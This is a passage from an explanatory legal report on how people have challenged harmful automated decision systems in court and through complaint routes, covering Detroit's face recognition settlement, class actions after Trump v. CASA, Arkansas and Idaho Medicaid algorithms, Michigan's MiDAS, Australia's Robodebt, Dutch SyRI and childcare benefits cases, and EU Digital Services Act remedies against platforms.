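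The police manual attached to the settlement limits face recognition searches to still images and to investigations of certain violent crimes and serious home invasions. A second examiner and a supervisor must approve each match. If prosecutors bring charges in a case that involved face recognition, the police must give them a report on the search, including the image used and anything that made it less reliable.

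Detroit also promised to audit arrests and warrants since 2017 that followed face recognition matches, and to notify prosecutors if it found any without independent support. Until June 2028, the city may not weaken the protections it added after Williams sued, and a federal judge can enforce the agreement.

Because of *Lyons*, Williams might not have won such an order at trial. A settlement can avoid that problem because the defendant consents to it. But only the parties to this settlement can ask the judge to enforce it, so the next person Detroit wrongly arrests would have to file a separate lawsuit or rely on Williams to act.

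### Orders that protect only the people who sued

US federal judges sometimes issued injunctions that stopped the government from applying a policy to anyone. In January 2025, President Trump ordered officials to deny citizenship to some children born in the United States, and three judges blocked the order nationwide. In *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that such "universal injunctions" probably exceed the judges' powers. An injunction may give the claimants "complete relief", but it may not go further just to protect people outside the case.

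People who aren't part of a lawsuit can still benefit incidentally from a court's order. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion gives the example of a woman who sues a neighbour for playing loud music at night. The court can help her only by ordering the neighbour to turn it down, which gives the whole street some peace. But if the music starts again, only she can enforce the order. Another neighbour would have to sue separately. He might be able to rely on the first court's findings, but not if the defendant were the federal government.

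How much of an automated system a court will halt may depend on whether the operator can exempt one person. An agency can stop using a fraud score for one named claimant and continue scoring everyone else. Exempting one pedestrian from a driverless car's faulty braking would be much harder. A face recognition camera is an even clearer case, because it would have to recognise a passer-by to exempt her. People harmed by physical machines and mass scanning may therefore have a better argument for a complete halt than people harmed by individual decisions.

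*CASA* leaves other options. The Court did not decide whether judges can still cancel a federal agency's action for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that governs how agencies make rules and decisions. And state courts follow their own rules on injunctions.

### What class actions can still do

The most direct way around *CASA* is a class action, because the order can protect every member of the class, including those who didn't sue. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Class Action Lawsuits and Classwide Injunctive Relief* (2026), the group must be too large for everyone to join the case individually, which usually means more than about forty people. Its members must share a legal or factual question, and those who sue on the group's behalf must have typical claims and protect the others' interests. For an injunction, the defendant must also have treated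 the class in a way that a single order could correct. Members of such a class have no right to notice or to opt out, so an order can protect people who never knew that a system had scored them.

After *CASA*, a federal judge in New Hampshire approved a nationwide class of children who would have lost citizenship, and the ruling protected all of them. The Supreme Court upheld that decision in June 2026, according to JURIST's *Supreme Court upholds birthright citizenship, blocks Trump executive order in landmark ruling*.

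Claims about automated systems often suit class actions, because an operator usually applies the same formula to everyone. Human involvement can weaken the case for a class action. In 2011, the Supreme Court rejected a class of about 1.5 million women who accused Walmart of discrimination, largely because local managers had made the pay and promotion decisions. An operator could likewise argue that its staff weigh each score differently. The claimants' best reply would be to challenge something that affected everyone, such as a missing notice or a faulty formula.

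Approving a group can take time, although some judges have done so provisionally on the day a case began. A judge may also be able to protect the group before approving it. In May 2025, the Supreme Court did this for a group of migrants facing deportation. The law professor William Rubenstein considers that decision especially significant in Harvard Law School's *Supreme Court decision an enormous assistance to plaintiffs seeking relief*.

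Lawyers disagree about how well class actions can replace universal injunctions. David Marcus argues in *The Class Action After Trump v. CASA* that no Supreme Court precedent this century prevents judges from quickly approving classes that challenge government policies. Bloomberg Government's *Class Actions, Already Weakened, Won't Replace Injunctions* predicts that the Court will restrict class actions as well, noting that a separate opinion in *CASA* urged judges to apply the requirements for them strictly. The 2026 citizenship ruling supports Marcus's argument, but the children in that case shared an unusually clear injury. People harmed by an algorithm in different ways may find it harder to get a class approved.

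### Making the order stick

A defendant who disobeys an injunction may be in contempt of court. In the United States, the claimant can ask the judge to impose fines that grow until the defendant complies. German courts can fine a defendant up to €250,000 for each violation. England's highest court held in 1993 that even a government minister can be in contempt for ignoring an injunction. Ignoring a declaration is not contempt, so the claimant may have to return to court for an injunction.

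It can be hard to tell whether an operator has complied with an order. A person can see that her payments have resumed, but not whether an agency has deleted a risk score or stopped sending it to investigators. An order is easier to enforce if it also requires records. Detroit's reports could help because a defendant's lawyer who obtains one can check whether the police followed the rules.

An operator may also replace the forbidden system with a similar one. US injunctions must describe what they forbid in reasonable detail, and a judge should not punish a defendant for contempt if there is a fair ground of doubt that the order covered its conduct. An order that names one program may therefore not cover its successor. Four years after the SyRI ruling, the Dutch parliament approved a law that critics call "Super SyRI", which deals with sharing data between public bodies.

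A case can continue even after the defendant changes the system being challenged. In 1993, the US Supreme Court let building contractors continue their case against Jacksonville, Florida, after the city had replaced the ordinance they were challenging with a similar one. In 2024, it let Yonas Fikre continue his challenge to his placement on the government's No Fly List, although officials had removed him and said that, based on what they knew at the time, they would not put him back. The Court wanted proof that the government would not do the same thing again.

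Claimants can guard against a replacement system that does the same harm by asking for an order that describes the harmful practice instead of the product. For example, the order might bar an agency from stopping anyone's payments because of an automated match until an official has checked the underlying records. But broad wording may also block a better system. Detroit's settlement handles this reasonably well. The city can propose changes to the rules, but when it asks its police board to approve them, it must also show them to the American Civil Liberties Union's Michigan branch, which helped represent Williams.

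## How have people overturned automated benefits decisions?

Benefits claimants have won some of the biggest cases against automated systems, mostly by showing that an agency lacked legal authority for its method or gave them no fair chance to dispute the result. But these cases took years, and some agencies kept using a system long after the first claimants had won their challenges to it.

### Care hours in Arkansas

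Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, pays carers in Arkansas to help disabled people at home with tasks such as dressing and bathing. Until 2016, nurses decided how many hours each person needed. The state's Department of Human Services then had nurses enter answers about each person's condition into an algorithm, which sorted people into groups, each with a set number of hours. The nurses could not adjust the result.

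Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, was among those whose care the department cut that year, according to an order by federal judge D.P. Marshall. He and other disabled people sued in state court, arguing that the department had not given the public proper notice of the new rule. They alleged that the algorithm had reduced their hours by an average of 43%. The trial judge temporarily barred the department from cutting their care, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that decision in November 2017. The court also held that they did not have to go through the department's own appeals before suing, according to the summary in Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*.

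The software also had mistakes. It handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, and it ignored some problems related to diabetes. The argument about public notice would have worked even without these mistakes.

The department could also repair this defect easily. In May 2018 the trial judge, Wendell Griffen, banned the algorithm until the department adopted it properly. The department responded with an emergency rule, which needs no public notice, and kept using the algorithm. Griffen held the department in contempt for "willful defiance", but the state Supreme Court overturned that finding 5-2 in April 2019, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. By then the department had held five public hearings and adopted a permanent rule, and Griffen had lifted his ban.

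The department switched to another method in January 2019. According to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, apparently written by the claimants' lawyers, the new system was simpler but found 30% of the people on the programme ineligible for any care. Many lost their care before they could appeal.

### Idaho's budget formula

In Idaho, a judge examined the formula itself. Adults with developmental disabilities there can live at home instead of in an institution, and Medicaid gives each of them a yearly budget for support. An assessor fills in a form about the person's needs, and software adds or subtracts money for each answer. For one claimant, K.C., the software started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, added $8,881.87 because of her living situation, and then made further adjustments.

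Idaho cut many budgets in July 2011, by as much as 42% according to the *Class Action Complaint* from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho, which represents the claimants. *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the ACLU's case page, reports that the state called its formula a trade secret. The claimants sued in January 2012. Judge B. Lynn Winmill blocked the cuts because the notices did not explain them, and later extended the order to everyone in the programme, about 3,600 people. This restored more than $16 million in support, according to the ACLU's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults*.

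The lawsuit also revealed how the state had built the tool. Its analysts started with 3,512 records and threw out about 1,300 that were plainly wrong. Many of the rest had identity numbers that matched nobody, or impossible figures, such as a budget of $24 million for one person. The statistical software could use only 733 records, about a fifth of the original set. The state estimated that the tool gave 10% to 15% of participants too little money.

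Winmill ruled in the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) that the tool was too unreliable to satisfy due process. He applied the test from the 1976 US Supreme Court case *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which weighs the claimant's interest, the risk of error and the value of extra safeguards, and the cost of those safeguards to the government. The claimants could lose the support that kept them out of institutions. The risk of error was high, since staff had raised 62% of the budgets they reviewed before the state abolished those reviews. People who asked for a review probably had stronger cases than average, but the state had never checked how many others had inadequate budgets.

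The remaining appeals were a poor safeguard. Managers could increase a budget only for "health and safety", which nobody had defined, and they gave no reasons when they refused. Nearly 39% of participants had no legal guardian. When a lawyer asked how the state made sure that people without help could appeal, a programme manager replied, "I'm not aware that we do anything." Winmill ordered the state to define its standard, give reasons, find each person a competent helper before confirming a cut, and let claimants use the assessor's scoring booklet at hearings. He also told it to work with the claimants' lawyers on a better tool.

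The state agreed to build one and aimed to finish by 2019. It missed that date and a court deadline of June 2022. It had chosen a commercial assessment whose publisher refused to let claimants see the manual. When Winmill ruled that they must have access, the publisher stopped working with Idaho. In March 2025 he held the state in contempt, mainly because it had decided on its own to delay the launch (*Memorandum Decision & Order*, 2025). He called whether the state had done enough "a close call" and ordered it to pay the claimants' lawyers for a year of monitoring work.

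Idaho was back to "square one" in January 2026, according to the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026). The old tool was still in use when Winmill made his contempt ruling. The delay is less damaging because each participant's budget stays at the highest level they have received since July 2011 (Idaho Department of Health and Welfare, *About the KW Lawsuit*). This protects long-standing participants best, since recent participants may have only the old tool's figures to fall back on.

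### Michigan's fraud accusations

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched MiDAS, a system that automated accusations of fraud. It compared what claimants had reported with information from employers. When the two did not match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, the system normally recorded a finding of fraud. The agency could then demand the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times their value, and take the money from wages and tax refunds.

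Some of the mismatches were artificial. Employers reported pay by the quarter, and the system spread it evenly across the weeks, so a person who lost a job halfway through could appear to have worked while claiming benefits.

A review usually credited to the state's auditor general found that 93% of about 22,000 automated fraud findings were wrong. In a fuller count in 2017, 85% of the 40,195 findings the system made alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which staff played some part. Human involvement may have helped, though the two groups of cases could have differed in other ways. But with 44% of findings wrong even when staff were involved, the agency did not have a working safeguard against false accusations.

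Claimants and a trade union sued in federal court in 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings that year. It settled in 2017, agreeing to review old cases and refund money. A separate class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, sought damages in state court for due process violations. The agency had taken Grant Bauserman's tax refund. Soon after he sued in September 2015, it voided its finding against him and returned the money.

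The state then argued that he had sued too late. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the six-month deadline ran from the day the agency took his money, not the day it sent the notice. In 2022 it ruled 4–3 that people could claim damages from the state for this kind of constitutional violation. Michigan agreed to pay $20 million that October, nine years after it started using MiDAS.

### How Robodebt invented debts

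Australia made an error like Michigan's on a national scale, in a scheme known as Robodebt. Between July 2015 and November 2019, its Department of Human Services took people's income from tax records, divided it evenly over a period, and compared the result with the earnings they had reported to the benefits agency, Centrelink. But benefits depended on actual earnings in each fortnight. If the average was higher than the reported figure, the person had to explain the difference, sometimes with payslips that were years old. If they did not, the department could declare a debt.

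Suppose, with invented rates, that a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and each dollar a person earns above A$100 a fortnight reduces it by 50 cents. A woman has no work for 13 fortnights and claims the full benefit. She then finds a job, stops claiming, and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights of the year. Her earnings for the year are A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

| For the 13 fortnights on benefit | Actual earnings | Averaged earnings |
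|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit due in total | A$6,500 | A$650 |
| Benefit received | A$6,500 | A$6,500 |
| Apparent debt | A$0 | A$5,850 |

She reported everything correctly and owes nothing, but averaging her earnings produces a debt of A$5,850. If b(y) is the benefit due to someone who earns y in a fortnight, the false part of the debt is the sum of b(actual earnings) − b(average earnings) over the fortnights in which she claimed.

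Averaging does not produce a debt for everyone with uneven earnings. Suppose another woman claims all year and earns A$400 every second fortnight. Her benefit should alternate between A$500 and A$350, for a yearly total of A$11,050. Averaging treats her as earning A$200 every fortnight, which would entitle her to A$450 each time, or A$11,700 for the year. By that calculation, the government owes her A$650. The false debts come mainly from spreading earnings from times when a person got little or no benefit over times when they needed it, so the method was especially unsuitable for people who moved in and out of work.

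### From one debt to 433,000

Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefits appeals, rejected averaging as proof of a debt in several cases in 2017. The government neither appealed nor changed its method. The rulings bound the government only in those cases, and the tribunal did not publish them, so other claimants could not easily learn that others had won.

Madeleine Masterton sued in the Federal Court in early 2019, but the department recalculated her debt to zero before a judge could rule on the method. It also backed down over the debt of a second claimant, Deanna Amato. But the department had taken her tax refund, and her small claim for interest helped her case continue. In November 2019 the government agreed to court orders declaring her debt invalid. That month it stopped raising debts from averaging alone, and lawyers started a class action led by Katherine Prygodicz.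 The government was facing both cases, so it is hard to say which had more influence.

The Australian government had asserted at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In 2020 it promised to cancel the debts and refund the money. The class action against it settled for a further A$112 million, which Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court of Australia approved in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). After A$8.4 million in legal costs, the settlement came to roughly A$260 for each of the 394,000 people who qualified.

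Murphy called the scheme a "shameful chapter", but saw little evidence that officials had known it was unlawful. He wrote that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. But a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to demand documents, later found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. It also found that officials told ministers in February 2015 that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet weeks later stated that no new legislation was needed, and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would stay the same.

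After the commission reported in July 2023, two members of the class sought to reopen the settlement because their lawyers had not had this evidence when they agreed to it, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). They wanted to add a claim for misfeasance in public office. An official commits this tort if they knew or did not care that their act was unlawful, and knew that it would probably hurt someone or were reckless about that risk.

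The government settled again in September 2025. Beach (2026) approved the deal on 23 June 2026 in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. It provides A$475 million in compensation on top of the earlier payments, plus up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. People who repaid a false debt can take A$1,750 without proving any other loss. Those who want more must have their losses assessed, with a limit of A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. For the first time, relatives can also claim if they became mentally ill after a death that a Robodebt contributed to.

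About 125,000 people have registered for the robodebt settlement, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). If all of them qualified, the average payment would be about A$3,500 after the litigation funder received its A$35 million. People who did not register get nothing, and any leftover money goes back to the government. Services Australia expects to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and to start the individual payments in mid-2028, according to its *New robodebt class action settlement*.

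### Two Dutch cases

Civil liberties groups and a trade union challenged SyRI, a Dutch fraud-detection system, by suing the state over the law behind it, so they did not have to show that anyone had received a wrong score. The law, in force since 2014, let public bodies combine many kinds of records, including those on work, housing, debts and benefits, to look for likely fraud. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the government could use new technology for it, but found that the law had too few safeguards for such a large intrusion and that outsiders could not check how the risk model worked.

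Meanwhile, a different Dutch system was ruining families. The tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare allowance fraud. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to choose applications for closer inspection. For years, one of the model's risk factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. An official reviewed each selected application without knowing why the model had chosen it.

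Much of the damage came from rules that people applied. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, the authority often reclaimed the whole year's allowance, which could be tens of thousands of euros. It refused many parents a normal repayment plan because it considered them cheats, and some lost their homes.

Going to court did not help most of these parents, because the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing approach for years, until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month. The government promised at least €30,000 to each recognised victim. A ruling like the one on SyRI would probably not have protected these parents, since officials could have applied the same repayment rule to families they picked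 by hand.

### Newer challenges

France's family benefits agency, CNAF, scores households on the risk that it has overpaid them and uses the scores to choose whom to inspect. Campaigners obtained details of the algorithm in November 2023. They found that it treated disabled people, single mothers and poorer people as higher risks, as Kayser-Bril reports in *Fighting in the Dark*. In October 2024, fifteen organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop the scoring, arguing that it discriminates and violates data protection law. The court had apparently not ruled by the end of 2025.

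CNAF could reply that a score is only a reason to check, and that poorer households may be overpaid more often because they claim benefits with more complicated rules. That could well be true, but people who had done nothing wrong would still bear the burden of inspection. Several French claimants told Kayser-Bril that they would not ask how the algorithm had treated them, for fear of attracting more scrutiny. The officials who handle such requests also oversee the payments.

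In the United States, patients and their families are suing UnitedHealth, an insurer that runs plans under the public Medicare programme for older people. They allege that it used software called nH Predict to end payments for care too early. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several of their claims but let the breach of contract claims continue. The case had not reached trial by the end of 2025.

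### How long each case took

| System | Harm began | First individual win | System stopped | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas care hours | 2016 | 2017, a temporary order | Replaced in January 2019 | No general payment for the cuts |
| Idaho budgets | 2011 | 2012, a temporary order | No replacement by January 2026 | Budgets restored, but no damages |
| MiDAS | 2013 | By 2015 | 2015, for fully automated fraud findings | Refunds by 2017; $20 million settlement agreed in 2022 |
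| Robodebt | 2015 | 2017 | November 2019 | Refunds from 2020; payments in 2022 and from late 2026 |
| SyRI | 2014, when its law took effect | None; groups challenged the law | 2020 | None |
| Dutch childcare benefits | By 2005; risk model from 2013 | By 2019 | Risk model in 2020 | From about 2020 |

### Why a claimant can win while the system carries on

An individual appeal usually decides whether one person owes a particular debt. An agency can lose, cancel that debt and keep sending debt letters to other people. In Idaho, hearing officers could only uphold a manager's budget decision or send it back. They could not change the budget themselves.

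An agency also has a strong incentive to give in before a court rules. Masterton's debt was about A$4,000, while the government expected Robodebt to provide most of the A$1.7 billion that a package of benefit measures was meant to save over five years. Cancelling her debt was cheaper than risking a judgment against the whole method. Claimants have good reasons to accept, too. They get what they wanted, avoid months of stress, and don't risk having to pay the agency's costs if they lose.

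There are some ways to stop an agency from ending a case by giving one claimant what she wants. She can ask for something the agency has not already given her, as Amato did when she claimed interest. A class action is harder to end by settling with one person, because thousands of others still have the same complaint. Organisations can also challenge the rule directly if the law gives them standing, as in the SyRI case. Australians would not have needed any of these methods if the government had treated the tribunal's rulings as a warning about everyone else's debts.

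### Why damages are so hard to get

State governments in the United States have sovereign immunity, so people generally cannot sue them for money without the state's consent. Federal courts can still order state officials to obey federal law in future. The Idaho claimants could therefore get their budgets restored, but not compensation for the harm they had suffered. A federal statute also allows successful civil rights claimants to recover legal fees, and Winmill awarded $400,234 for the first four years.

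Claimants can also sue officials personally, but "qualified immunity" protects officials unless they violated a right that was already clearly established. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, people whom MiDAS had accused sued agency officials and the private companies that worked on the system. In January 2019 a federal appeals court let their due process claim against the officials go ahead, because the right to notice and a hearing before losing benefits was clearly established. But the case seems to have ended in 2023, when the same court ruled for the remaining defendants. This makes *Bauserman* unusual, and because that case rests on Michigan's constitution, courts in other states do not have to follow it.

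A contractor usually lacks the state's immunity, but it has other defences. The constitutional right to due process applies to the state, so a claimant must show that the company acted closely enough with the agency to share its responsibility. The company can also reply that it built what the agency ordered, and that officials chose to treat an unanswered questionnaire as fraud. That defence is fair if the agency wrote the rule, but much weaker if the contractor made a coding mistake, like the one involving cerebral palsy in Arkansas. Even then, the claimant must prove which mistake affected her and that the company owed her a duty to avoid it.

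Australia's government does not have the same general immunity, but the Robodebt claimants had difficulty finding a suitable legal claim. Murphy thought they could recover the money taken from them but doubted that the government owed them a duty of care in negligence. Beach considered the later misfeasance claim stronger, particularly for the period after the problems became obvious in 2017. The government settled both times without admitting liability, so no court has decided whether either claim would have succeeded.

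### The agencies' reasons

Agencies had understandable reasons to automate. Formulas can treat similar people alike, whereas two nurses may disagree, and governments have to recover genuine overpayments. The courts rarely objected to automation as such. Winmill noted that care at home can be better and cost less, and he did not demand a perfect budget tool.

Winmill was less persuaded by Idaho's argument that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed, since hundreds of people could still have too little. The state also wanted to keep the scoring booklet out of hearings because its publisher feared copying. Winmill took the concern seriously but thought that a protective order and access to only the relevant pages would address most of it.

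States have had more success arguing practical necessity. Arkansas told its courts that without the algorithm it had no way to assess anyone. The claimants' lawyer replied that nurses could go back to making the decisions, and two dissenting judges also thought the state hadn't proved an emergency. But almost 2,400 applicants were waiting for a decision when the ban ended, so the interruption harmed other disabled people. In 2025, Winmill refused to let Idaho claimants opt out of the old formula because he thought redesigning the temporary rules would delay a permanent replacement.

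The argument that these systems save money looks weakest in Australia. The New Daily reports that Robodebt cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, while the whole package of measures that included it was expected to save A$1.7 billion.

### What Australian litigators have learned

*Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists* (Fraser and Stardust, 2025) reports interviews of about an hour each with twenty Australian lawyers, academics, policy advisers and consumer advocates about public interest lawsuits over automated decisions. The researchers found the interviewees through their own contacts and then through recommendations. The results are therefore a guide to what experienced people think, but they can't show how often such lawsuits succeed.

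Almost all the interviewees saw some role for lawsuits, though litigators were keener on them than academics, some of whom preferred rules that would prevent the harm. Min Guo, a barrister for the Robodebt claimants, described the work as "retrofitting" old legal claims to new problems. Australia has no national bill of rights, so lawyers look for whichever existing claim fits. One lawyer used property law to stop the government confiscating immigration detainees' phones.

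Several interviewees favoured suing for negligence because it can bring damages, which attract funders, and doesn't require proof of bad intent. Murphy's doubts about negligence in the Robodebt case suggest some caution about this approach, at least for claims against the government. These interviewees were more pessimistic about discrimination law, which offers small payments and is poorly suited to cases where software disadvantages people without anyone intending it.

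The interviewees also thought a lawsuit could be useful even if it failed, though this may be little comfort to the claimant. A Melbourne fertility clinic sued the city council for not preventing harassment outside the clinic. It lost, but politicians learned from the ruling that the council had no duty to act, which strengthened the case for a new law. Carney, one of the interviewees, said that powerful defendants settle cases one at a time to hide a wider problem, and that this had delayed effective action against Robodebt.

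The interviewees wanted more openness about automated systems, better ways to collect complaints and spot patterns, and more money for legal work. They were particularly worried about the risk of having to pay the other side's legal costs. In an Australian class action, the lead claimants bear that risk alone, although everyone in the class may benefit. The first Robodebt class action avoided this problem because its law firm, Gordon Legal, worked without a guaranteed fee and promised to cover any costs order against the lead claimants. Murphy thought it unlikely that anyone could have brought the case otherwise.

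## What can people do when online platforms or AI-generated content harm them?

Platforms can harm people by deleting their posts or by leaving up posts that attack them. Someone whose post is deleted has an account, a decision to contest and usually an appeal button. A person attacked in a post may have none of these, even when the platform recommends the post to strangers. The same may be true when someone uses an AI model to make a picture of her. The European Union now gives people in both positions a complaints procedure. In the United States, they often have to go to court, where platforms have strong defences.

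### The European complaint route

Under Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, anyone can notify a hosting company that a particular item is illegal. The notice must identify the item, explain why it is illegal and, except in child sexual abuse cases, give the sender's name and email address. The DSA sets no fixed deadline for an answer. But if the notice makes the illegality clear without a detailed legal analysis, the law treats the platform as knowing about the item, and the platform can become liable for it unless it acts quickly.

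When a platform removes a post, limits its reach or suspends an account, Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires it to give the author reasons. These must include the rule the platform says the author broke and whether it used software to decide. The platform must also tell the person who reported the post what it decided and how to challenge the decision, but it doesn't have to give that person the same detail.

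Article 20 of the DSA gives both of them at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform may not decide these complaints by software alone. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that people contested 165 million decisions this way in the DSA's first two years and that platforms reversed about 30% of them.

Under Article 21, either person can take the dispute to an independent settlement body that a national regulator has certified, with or without complaining to the platform first. The body can charge them at most a nominal fee, and its decision does not bind the platform.

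People can also complain to their national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator, that a platform has broken the DSA (Article 53), and seek compensation for losses the breach caused (Article 54). Hosting a harmful post does not by itself break the DSA, so a claimant would have to show a breach by the platform itself, such as having no working way to receive her notice.

| Step | Author of a removed post | Person harmed by a post, with no account |
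|---|---|---|
| Notice (Article 16) | Not needed | Yes, if she considers the post illegal |
| Reasons (Article 17) | Yes | No, only the outcome and how to challenge it |
| Internal complaint (Article 20) | Yes | Yes, once she has sent a notice |
| Settlement body (Article 21) | Yes | Yes, once she has sent a notice, if the body covers her kind of dispute |
| Complaint to the regulator (Article 53) | Yes | Only if she counts as a "recipient of the service" |
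| Compensation (Article 54) | Yes | Only if she counts as a "recipient of the service" |

The DSA defines a recipient as someone who uses the service, including to look for information. A woman who opens a public page to see a fake picture of herself probably qualifies, even without an account. If she has only heard about the picture, the platform could argue that she does not qualify. She could still rely on the GDPR, which lets people claim compensation for unlawful use of their personal data whether or not they use the service.

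### What one settlement body decided

Appeals Centre Europe, a settlement body in Dublin, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms. RTÉ (2025) reported that it charges the companies a fee for each case and is free for users. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it made about 10,300 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. Its staff could examine the content in only 2,907 of these cases, and they disagreed with the platform in 59% of those.

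| What the complainant challenged | Decisions after review | Share that went against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Content the platform left up | About 2,150 | 63% |
| Content the platform removed | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| A suspended account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

In the other 7,378 cases, mostly about suspended accounts, the platform did not hand over the content, so the centre ruled for the complainant by default. Counting these cases would raise the complainants' success rate to 88%, but a default ruling is not evidence that the platform was wrong.

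The 63% figure may also be misleading, because three civil society groups brought more than 1,000 of the cases about content left up and won 68% of them. Such groups know the platforms' rules and can pick clear violations, so platforms may handle ordinary reports better than the figure suggests.

The centre seems to be less helpful to people who want something taken down because it targets them personally. It overruled platforms in 70% of cases where they had left up alleged hate speech, but in only 37% of those about harassment or bullying. It reviewed 229 removals of nudity or sexual content, but only 18 cases in which someone wanted such content removed. This may be partly because the centre does not accept disputes about impersonation or child sexual abuse material. It also judges posts by the platform's rules, not by the law, so a victim whose main complaint is that a picture is illegal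 may need to complain elsewhere.

Platforms often don't comply when a complainant wins. The centre knew of only a handful of cases in which platforms had acted on its decisions for the three groups. In the rest, they rejected the decision or did not respond. In March 2026, a non-profit group complained about a TikTok video in which someone had used AI to attribute false statements about the war in Ukraine to a newsreader. The centre found that the video broke TikTok's rules, but it was still online in mid-April. Decisions also take 65 days on average, by which time most of the people who will ever see a post have probably seen it.

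### Suing a platform in Poland

Unlike a settlement body, a court can order the platform to act. This can take a long time, as the Polish case *SIN v. Facebook* shows.

SIN is a small charity that teaches young people about the risks of drugs. In 2018 Facebook deleted its page, which had 16,000 followers, and one of its groups for breaking the platform's rules, but didn't say which posts broke them. Instagram removed a SIN account in January 2019. SIN used the appeal button without success. Kayser-Bril reports that questions from people trying to avoid an overdose or infection fell from several a day to very few, so the removal also hurt people who had no dispute with Facebook.

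SIN sued Facebook in Warsaw in May 2019. Within weeks, the court issued an interim order that stopped Facebook from deleting SIN's remaining pages and made the company preserve those it had already removed. But Facebook refused to accept the court papers because nobody on its Irish litigation team spoke Polish. The court made SIN pay for a translation, and SIN raised the money, about €2,000, from donors. Facebook did not respond to the claim until September 2020 (timeline in Panoptykon Foundation's *SIN vs Facebook case*).

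In March 2024 the court ruled for SIN. It found that Meta (formerly Facebook) had violated SIN's freedom of expression and damaged its reputation by blocking it without warning, explanation or a real chance to appeal, according to *Civil Society Drug Policy Initiative (SIN) v Meta* by Wardyński & Partners, the law firm that represented SIN for free. The court ordered Meta to restore the pages and apologise. Meta appealed, arguing among other things that its terms send such disputes to Ireland. The pages were still missing in May 2025, according to EDRi's *Six years in court fighting against arbitrary censorship* (2025).

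The EU's Digital Services Act would now entitle SIN to the explanation it never got. But in April 2025 Poland was the only EU country that had not named a Digital Services Coordinator, so Polish users had no national regulator to complain to. They can use a dispute settlement body from another EU country, and a Polish anti-racism group has taken many disputes to one of these, Appeals Centre Europe.

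Some claimants have been quicker. The Dutch group Bits of Freedom won a court order requiring Meta to let users choose a feed that does not rely on profiling. One working day before the appeal hearing, Meta dropped its argument that it had complied with the EU's Digital Services Act, according to EDRi's *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom*.

People who appear in content have also won in Warsaw. Fraudulent adverts on Facebook and Instagram used the faces of the businessman Rafał Brzoska and the television presenter Omenaa Mensah. One featured a deepfake (an AI-made imitation) of Brzoska explaining how he makes money from investments, and another falsely reported an assault on Mensah. Brzoska and Mensah reported the adverts, but Meta removed only some.

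Under the DSA, a company that only stores other people's content is not liable for it until it knows the content is illegal. In March 2026 the Warsaw Court of Appeal held that Meta could not use this defence for adverts, because it approves them, takes payment and helps find an audience for them. This account comes from *A Warsaw judgment with global implications for Meta's advertising model*, published by XYZ.pl, a news site in which the claimants' fund invests. The court upheld the interim order protecting Mensah but struck out Brzoska's, which was so broad that Meta might have had to screen ordinary business posts. His lawyers plan to ask for a narrower one.

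The CJEU went further in *Russmedia*, a Romanian case it decided in December 2025. Someone had posted an advert on an online marketplace that falsely offered a woman's sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. The site removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. The court held that the marketplace shared responsibility for the personal data in the advert. *The controller of personal data in advertisements published on the website* (2025), from the Polish data protection authority UODO, explains that such sites must identify adverts containing sensitive data before publication, and check that the advertiser is the person described or has that person's explicit consent. These checks protect bystanders better than fast removal after a complaint, which in this case came too late to stop the advert spreading.

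### Section 230 and violence that starts online

In the United States, a platform's main defence is Section 230 of the Communications Act, which Congress passed in 1996. It bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. If a stranger posts a lie about a woman on Facebook, she can sue the stranger but generally not Facebook, even if Facebook knew about the lie and left it up. The law also protects platforms that take posts down in good faith, and the First Amendment gives them a right to choose what to carry, so a group like SIN would probably lose in the United States as well.

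Relatives of people killed in attacks have tried to get around Section 230 by suing over a platform's design, arguing that its algorithms radicalised the killer. These relatives are bystanders, since the victims may never have used the platform. They have also faced the separate obstacle of having to show that the platform caused the killing or took part in it.

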